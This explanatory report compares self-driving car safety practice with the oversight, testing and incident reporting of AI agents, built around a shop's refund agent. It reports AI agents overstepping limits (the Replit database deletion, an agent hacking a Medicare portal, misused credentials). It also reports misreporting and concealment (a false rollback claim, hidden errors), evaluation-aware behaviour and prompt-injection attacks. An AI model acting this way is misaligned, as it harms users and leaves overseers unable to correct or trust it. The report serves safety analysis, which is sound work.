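The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was making auto mode the default. Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that it still misses 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison would rather restrict what agents can reach.

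People did better in an independent experiment, though still not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these seven. The figure falls to 32% without one fairly harmless phone call to an airport, which 88% of them allowed.

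Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, while Anthropic's testers saw commands, and often many more prompts. That could explain much of the difference in results, but the two studies also tested different kinds of bad actions.

Yan also tested a popular remedy, letting people set rules in advance. Each person in one group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% for the group that reviewed every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about. Yan recruited extra people for this group only, so the comparison isn't fully random. Still, a shop manager who sets every rule to "ask" probably gains very little.

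Many people skip live supervision and check the result afterwards. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers who gave agents small tasks glanced at the work in progress or didn't watch at all. But people also make mistakes when they check finished work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, people and the agent together got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium pass. When the task was to add one pizza to an online shopping cart, one person and their agent also added garlic puffs and fries.

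The researchers then designed a clearer display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people is too few to measure these effects precisely. Still, a company that judged the display by speed or user confidence would have considered it a clear success.

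### Approving prompts and watching a road

Approving prompts invites the same complacency as supervising a level 2 car, but the approver has more time to respond. An agent waits at a prompt, while a driver may have only seconds to take over. No payment goes through while the approver is at lunch, whereas a level 2 car keeps going even if its driver is asleep. A prompt therefore protects against an absent supervisor, but not against one who clicks "yes" without reading.

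The approver also sees less than a driver watching the road, usually only a description of what the agent is about to do. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that the most common agent error in a small study was a mismatch between the agent's description and its actual action. In one case the agent's list of actions said that it had clicked 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July. The shop's prompt should therefore take the amount and the recipient from the payment system, not from the agent's summary.

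Asking for approval less often should help, but probably not enough. Suppose 10 of the shop's 1,000 daily refunds are wrong. If staff review all 1,000 and catch 5% of the bad ones, the rate Anthropic's testers fell to after many prompts, they will catch one every two days. If they review only the 100 largest, which include 4 of the bad ones, and catch 17%, they will catch about two every three days. That is a better result with a tenth of the reviews, but more than nine bad refunds a day still get through, so the shop has to rely mainly on spending caps to limit losses.

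People may be better at reviewing larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but they show that people are reading the plans. The shop could therefore have a manager review a proposed change to the refund rules, or a day's unusual cases in one batch.

### What counts as a safe stop

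A car is usually safer once it has stopped, if it stops somewhere sensible. Whether stopping makes an agent safer depends on which step it has reached. Suppose the refund agent marks the order "refund pending", sends the money, marks the order "paid", and then emails the customer.

| Agent stops after | What is left | Safe next step |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the order "pending" | No money has moved | Remove the mark |
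| Sending the money | The customer has the money, but the order still says "pending" | Check with the payment provider, then mark the order "paid" |
| Marking the order "paid" | The customer hasn't heard anything | Send the email |

Halting is safe after the first step, but after the second it leaves a record that could lead another copy of the agent to pay again. Rolling back is worse at that point, because restoring the shop's database to its state before the refund erases the record of the payment while the customer keeps the money. The safest choice is usually to finish the current refund and accept no new ones, much as a car with a minor fault drives on to a better stopping place. But if the fault is in the payments, the agent has to halt at once and a person has to deal with whatever is left unfinished.

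The shop can make all of these stops safer by giving each refund a unique reference number. The payment provider can then refuse a second payment with the same number. The ten-minute delay in the table of limits also helps, because the shop can still cancel a refund until the delay ends.

Cars have no equivalent of rollback, which works very well when an agent changes only files. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. Agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions for the user. Rollback can't undo a password leak, so the file system asks the user before it opens sensitive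 files.

Without such protection, the damage is often permanent. Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and 40% of the harmful cases with a known outcome were unrecoverable. The true share is probably lower, because people are more likely to post about a disaster than about a file they quickly recovered. In the reports that described the agent's reaction, 68% of the agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and an agent can't begin a safe stop if it hasn't noticed the damage.

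In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, during a freeze in which he had told it to change nothing. The agent then wrongly reported that a rollback wouldn't work, but Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit responded by separating the databases that agents use for development from the live ones. A login without access to the live database would have prevented the deletion even if the agent failed to follow Lemkin's instruction.

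The stop control needs the same independence. Yan describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her real inbox, despite an instruction to confirm before acting, and didn't stop when she told it to. If the shop's off-switch is a message to the agent, it may fail the same way. Cancelling the agent's access to the payment system will work whatever the model does, though staff will still have to deal with the refunds it left unfinished.

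Agents can also stop themselves and ask. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this for high-stakes work, where asking or declining to act is better than a confident error. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments. In auto mode, a person also has to step in after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session.

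The person then needs enough information to take over. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes "return of control", a feature of Amazon's agent platform that lets a person change the details of an action or add context before it goes ahead. At the shop, a staff member could change a $400 refund to $40 and let the agent finish the case, which is closer to remote assistance than to a driver taking the wheel.

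### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

A self-driving car can meet unexpected situations on the road, but it can only steer, brake and accelerate. A coding agent can write and run new programs, so nobody can list all its possible actions in advance. A refund agent with a few fixed tools is much more like the car, which is a good reason to give it only those tools.

*Hostile instructions.* Unlike rain, which doesn't adapt to a car's limits, a fraudster who discovers the agent's $50 limit will claim $49. Someone can also hide instructions in content that the agent reads, for example by writing in a complaint that a manager has already approved $900. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a since-repaired flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A specially written email could expose private data without the user clicking on anything.

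Defences have improved a great deal. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks (ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios) succeeded against three recent Claude models running in auto mode. The upper 95% bound on the success rate is about 0.4% if the attempts were independent, and closer to 4% if all ten attempts at a scenario tend to turn out the same way. Both figures apply only to those 72 scenarios, and a real attacker can keep inventing new ones. The payment system therefore has to refuse the $900 even if the agent believes the message.

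*Speed and copies.* An agent can make hundreds of payments before anyone reads the first alert. Fifty copies with the same fault will make the same mistake, as seven Waymo cars did when they entered closed lanes on one day. If each copy had its own limit of $3,000 an hour, the shop could lose $150,000 in an hour, so a single limit has to cover all the copies together. The shop can also stop every copy at once, as Waymo restricted its whole fleet on the day of the flood.

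*Misread permission.* A passenger gives a robotaxi a destination, which is hard to misunderstand, while people give agents vague instructions. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it could have been someone else's. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that tools distinguish between what an agent is technically allowed to do and what the user intended. Access rights can enforce only the first. Misread permission seems the most serious of the differences, because an agent can stay within every written limit and still refund the wrong person.

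| Driving practice | Verdict for agents | Reason or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Written operating limits | Carries over with changes | Other systems must enforce them, and caps must cover all copies together |
| Checking measurable limits during operation | Carries over | Software can check amounts and access exactly |
| Levels of automation | Carries over with changes | Each kind of action needs its own level and a named person to catch errors |
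| Constant human supervision | Does not carry over | People approve too much, and agents act too fast to watch |
| Takeover requests | Carries over with changes | The agent can usually wait, so the person needs good information more than a fast warning |
| Minimal risk condition | Carries over with changes | The safe stop differs from step to step |
| Remote assistance | Carries over | Staff can correct a case while the agent finishes it |
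| Restricting the whole fleet at once | Carries over | One change to access rights stops every copy |

The conclusion about supervision is the most open to dispute. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and a careful engineer checking one database command may well catch a mistake that software misses. But making one important decision with time to think is very different from watching an agent all day. The shop should reserve staff review for cases like the $400 refund, and set the other limits on the assumption that nobody is watching.

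## Tests, safety cases and event records for AI agents

Spending caps limit what the refund agent's mistakes can cost. Before letting the agent pay real customers, the shop also needs to know how often it makes mistakes. Afterwards, the shop needs records it can use to explain the mistakes that still happened.

### Four stages of testing

The shop can begin by testing its agent on *simulated accounts*, in a copy of its order and payment systems with invented customers and no real money. A second language model plays the customers. In 2024, the company Sierra published τ-bench, a benchmark of this kind for customer service in shops and airlines. It checks the database at the end of the conversation, so an agent that writes a reassuring email but forgets the refund will fail. The best agents at the time had less than a 25% chance of solving a retail task eight times in a row. Newer models do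 much better, but the shop should still repeat its tests, because an agent that handles a complaint correctly once may get it wrong the next time.

Simulation also lets the shop stage rare events, such as a payment service that stops responding just after it has sent the money.

The second stage is *replay*. The agent gets last year's requests, with the order records as they stood on the day of each request, and the shop compares the agent's decisions with the staff's. Suppose they differ in 60 cases out of 1,000. An experienced reviewer who doesn't know who made which decision might find the agent wrong in 20, the staff wrong in 25, and both decisions defensible in 15. The reviewer will miss mistakes that both made unless they also check a sample of the cases where the decisions matched. As with recorded drives, replay can't show what would have happened after a different decision. If the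 agent asks for a photo of the broken kettle and the clerk didn't, the record doesn't include the customer's reply.

In *shadow mode*, the agent drafts a decision on every live request while staff make the real one without seeing the draft. This tests the agent on current customers and current fraud, but not on how people would reply to it.

Finally, in a *staged release*, the agent handles 1% of requests, then 10%, then more. At 1%, it would handle ten requests a day and take 300 days to reach 3,000, so this stage can reveal only frequent faults. At 10%, it would reach 3,000 in a month.

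### What 3,000 clean tasks show

If the agent completes 3,000 tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, by the same formula that RAND applied to fatal crashes. At 1,000 requests a day, the agent could still fail an average of once a day. Across ten shops of this size, it could fail ten times a day. Lowering that bound to one failure a day across all ten would take 30,000 tasks without a failure.

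Ten failures a day might be tolerable if each costs at most $50, but not if each reveals one customer's address to another customer. The shop therefore needs a separate count and limit for each kind of failure.

The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent, that they represent the agent's future work, and that the agent stays the same. If testers wrote 100 stories and reworded each one 30 times, they may have only about 100 independent tests, which would raise the bound to 3%.

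Most shops rent their model from a developer, which may update or retire it. A new refund policy or a new tool can change the agent's behaviour too. After each change, the shop has to rerun its tests and decide how far the earlier results still count, as self-driving developers do with miles driven on old software.

Hostile users cause a different problem. Suppose some trick works every time, but none of the 3,000 tests included it. Someone posts it online, and the next day 200 of the shop's 1,000 requests use it. The failure rate jumps to 20% although the agent hasn't changed. Tests with hired attackers are therefore better for estimating how much effort a successful attack takes than how often one will happen.

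Khlaaf rejects failure rates for software more generally. Hardware parts fail at random, whereas software failures are systematic, with causes that only a design change can remove. This is a good reason not to treat a failure rate as a fixed property of the agent. But the daily mix of requests is partly random, so a rate measured on a random sample of real requests can still predict next week's failures if next week's customers are similar, though it won't help anyone find the fault.

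### Agents that recognise a test

In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and to use their full pollution controls only during those tests. A language model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it, because test cases often look artificial.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real conversations, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both the model and people did better when the transcripts showed agents using tools.

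A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found in 2025 that models took fewer covert actions when they were more aware of being tested. Anthropic reported that year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more in some tests.

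By February 2026, the problem had limited an outside evaluation. Apollo told Anthropic that outputs from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested very often. Apollo said that, without substantial further experiments, the results could therefore provide little evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developers intended.

The shop's calculation can be badly wrong even if the agent doesn't recognise every test. Suppose the agent breaks the refund rules in 1% of real cases, but recognises 97% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its failure rate in testing is then 0.03%, and it has about a 41% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure. If it does, the shop would calculate an upper bound of 0.1%, when the true rate is ten times that.

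Shadow mode helps because the requests are real, although the agent may still detect that its payments never go through. The shop should also audit a random sample of cases after launch. If the agent fails more often in those cases than in testing, either the tests were unrepresentative or the agent behaved differently during them.

### No miles driven and no settled human benchmark

A mile is a crude unit, but a mile on a given street is roughly the same for every robotaxi company. An AI agent's task could be issuing a $20 refund or working on a bank's software for three days, and a company can increase its task count by splitting the same work into smaller tasks.

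In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain why incident counts alone can't measure risk. A rise could mean that systems have become more dangerous, that more people are using them, or that journalists are paying more attention. For self-driving cars, they could divide the number of incidents by the miles driven in California's records. For deepfakes, the best substitute they had was the number of "stars" that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to deepfake software. This is a weak measure of use, because someone can star a program without ever running it.

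They propose that experts place each type of incident in one of six phases, from no recorded occurrence through rapid expansion to rare and under control. Public health agencies did something similar during the COVID-19 pandemic, when case counts were unreliable. A government could use the phases to decide when to require reports, but a shop couldn't use them to compare its agent with its staff.

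The human data needed for the comparison is missing too. Police forces record crashes, but nobody collects data on the wrong refunds that clerks pay across thousands of shops. Clerks' performance also depends on their experience and how much time they have for each case.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. METR defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task that the model completes half the time. This measures ability, and the shop needs a success rate far above 50%. The time horizon is also becoming harder to apply. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes AI research skills that are growing fast and getting harder to measure. One obstacle is cost, because timing people on week-long tasks means paying for many weeks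 of work.

The best benchmark for the agent is probably the shop's own staff, handling the same requests, with a reviewer who doesn't know whether the staff or the agent made each decision. In the replay example, the staff made 25 mistakes and the agent made 20, a difference that chance could easily produce. The shop would need more cases to tell which was better.

### From safety cases to risk reports

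Clymer and colleagues brought the safety case to advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). They describe four arguments a developer could make:

- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Outside controls would stop it.
- It could cause one, but it can be trusted not to.
- Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

The first argument is the easiest to test, but it stops holding as models improve. The refund shop relies mostly on the second, since its payment system blocks a $900 refund whatever the agent tries.

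Korbak and colleagues worked out the second argument for an agent inside an AI company in *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025). A *red team*, which plays the attacker, builds a version of the agent that tries to smuggle out data, and the developer measures how often the controls stop it. The argument holds only if the red team is at least as good at evading the controls as the real agent, and the controls work as well in deployment as in the test.

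Developers have since turned to *risk reports*, which estimate how large a risk is, whereas a safety case argues that the risk is acceptable. In a pilot report in 2025, Anthropic argued that the sabotage risk from two of its Claude models was "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) looks much more like a safety case. Its section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, rests on eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The report also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

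That limitation could weaken several claims at once. Suppose three checks on a model would each miss severe misalignment 30% of the time. All three would miss it only 2.7% of the time if their errors were independent, but the figure could be close to 30% if they all fail because the model recognises tests.

The August report also disclosed that Anthropic's filters against bioweapon requests had mistakenly been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic hadn't noticed this earlier, and it retroactively changed its February risk rating to a worse one, notes *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists. A safety case therefore needs evidence that a filter is on, as well as evidence that it works. Anthropic deserves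 credit for publishing the error, since few outsiders could have discovered it.

### What outside reviewers found

METR has reviewed several of these reports. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but judged the published evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including results from its own tests.

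Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

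The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that it put Anthropic's central estimate just below two and that Anthropic thought exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The same week, as Cotra notes, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

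An estimate of 1.97 can't show that the true value is below 2 when the uncertainty is this large. In its separate assessment of Anthropic's progress in October, METR estimated the speed-up at about 2 but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A developer setting an operating limit for a car would leave a margin for this uncertainty and start slowing down well before the estimate reached the limit.

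Readers can't check the estimate for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other developers go faster, which is a real concern.

### How independent are the assessors?

Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

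The terms for outside reviews have improved quickly. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, Anthropic could edit METR's summary. Anthropic could veto publication of a review in October, though *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic made no redactions. In the November reviews, Anthropic could only redact, and METR could disclose where redactions mattered.

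| | UN type approval authority | NHTSA | Assessors at AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The manufacturer chooses where to apply | The law | The developer |
| Before launch | Must approve the vehicle type | Approves nothing | Approve nothing |
| If the company withholds evidence | Can refuse approval | Can demand it by law | Can say so publicly |
| After a serious fault | Can withdraw approval | Can order a recall | Can publish findings, with redactions |

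Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close socially to Anthropic's staff, it has too few people, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges the social ties. Its October assessment used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, at a company whose models change every few months.

The point about authority seems the strongest. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work and has contradicted it in public, which is some evidence of independent judgement. But a METR assessor who found a model dangerous could only say so, while California's DMV could take Waymo's cars off the freeways. Anthropic has compared its assessors to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have legal powers.

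Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standard claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and that there are no settled methods for measuring it. Assessors therefore have little to verify, and legal powers wouldn't change that. Vehicle authorities face a milder version of this problem, since they have to judge what a "competent and careful" driver would do, but they can at least count crashes. Cotra proposes publishing more of the evidence so that outsiders can argue about it and develop standards, which heavy redaction prevents.

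### A record of who authorised what

Suppose a customer of the shop receives $400 by mistake. The payment provider's record shows the amount, the recipient and the name of the employee who approved the payment. A fuller record might look like this:

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Agent's input | Complaint from the customer, containing the sentence "your manager has already approved $400" |
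| 10:03 | Payment system | Agent requests $400; held because it exceeds $50 |
| 10:09 | Approval screen | Employee sees "$400, approved by manager" and clicks "yes" |
| 10:19 | Payment provider | Sends $400 |

The payment record alone makes the employee look careless. The full record shows that the agent treated a customer's claim as a manager's decision and passed it on to the employee as fact, although no manager had authorised anything. The shop should remind staff to check, and also fix how the agent labels its sources and what the approval screen displays.

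*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of such incidents into three kinds: the system, its context (which would include the customer's misleading sentence), and errors in how the agent understood or reasoned about the task. To tell them apart, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools.

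For the refund agent, each event record should therefore hold:

- the version of the model, its instructions and the refund policy in force
- everything the agent read, with its source
- the exact action it requested, and the result reported by the other system
- the login it used, who granted that access, and when the access expires
- who approved the action and exactly what they saw

The payment system and the other tools should write their own log entries, because an agent that can edit its own log could hide its errors there. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that the incidents OpenAI disclosed in September included models hiding errors and misusing credentials. Qi and colleagues recommend tamper-evident logs, in which any later change leaves a trace. They also recommend removing personal data where possible, since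 a complete record of a refund may include a customer's address and medical excuse.

An agent's written reasoning is useful, but it is weaker evidence than a record of what the agent read and did. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic put hints to the answers in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. Investigators should compare the reasoning with the record, then rerun the case without the sentence they suspect influenced the agent. The rerun requires the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn.

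### What the law requires

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicles, Standing General Order | Serious crashes with automation in use | 5 days | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Deaths, serious harm, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Most duties postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
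| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code suggests 2 to 15 days | Duty since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. But its high-risk categories cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, so an AI agent that handles a shop's refunds probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

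SB 53 sets a high threshold for critical safety incidents. Three of the four kinds involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. In the fourth kind, a model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

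The American vehicle rule is easier to apply, because a company has to report a serious crash whether or not the automation was at fault. Under SB 53's fourth category, the company first has to decide whether a catastrophe has become more likely, and it has an incentive to say no. Both rules miss most dangerous behaviour that injures nobody.

### Did reporting work for the Medicare breach?

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent working on a task about medical spending broke into an Australian government website. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute, then hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw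 patients' records.

| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaches the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented it | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's staff read the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office knows | About 19 September | 92 |

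SB 53 probably didn't require a report, since nobody was hurt and the agent apparently wasn't deceiving OpenAI. If the five-day vehicle rule had applied from 12 August, the government would have known by 17 August, 24 days sooner. But 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI documented the breach, and a reporting deadline can't start until the company knows about a breach.

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, after another incident in July involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI needed a monitor that could alert staff the same day, or a network restriction that blocked the agent from systems it had no permission to use.

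According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said the later delay came from wanting to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Meanwhile, the portal still had a weakness that someone else could have used. A two-line warning in August would have let the agency begin repairs.

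The government was slow too. OpenAI had written to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. A developer should find a named contact and phone them, and a government that expects such warnings needs an office that can pass them on within hours. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response. The government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

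OpenAI has also begun to publish incidents voluntarily. In September it released six, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October it had published 19, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of the newest four "critical" but didn't discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

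These disclosures help other developers learn what can go wrong, and OpenAI deserves some credit for making them when the law probably didn't require most. But they come too late to serve as warnings, and they can't show how often OpenAI's agents misbehave. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and 19 cases in billions of runs would be a reassuring rate only if it had found nearly every instance of misbehavior.

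Outside investigation is also less developed for AI agents than for vehicles. METR has published a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident. The National Transportation Safety Board can legally demand records after a serious crash, while METR depends on companies agreeing to share theirs.
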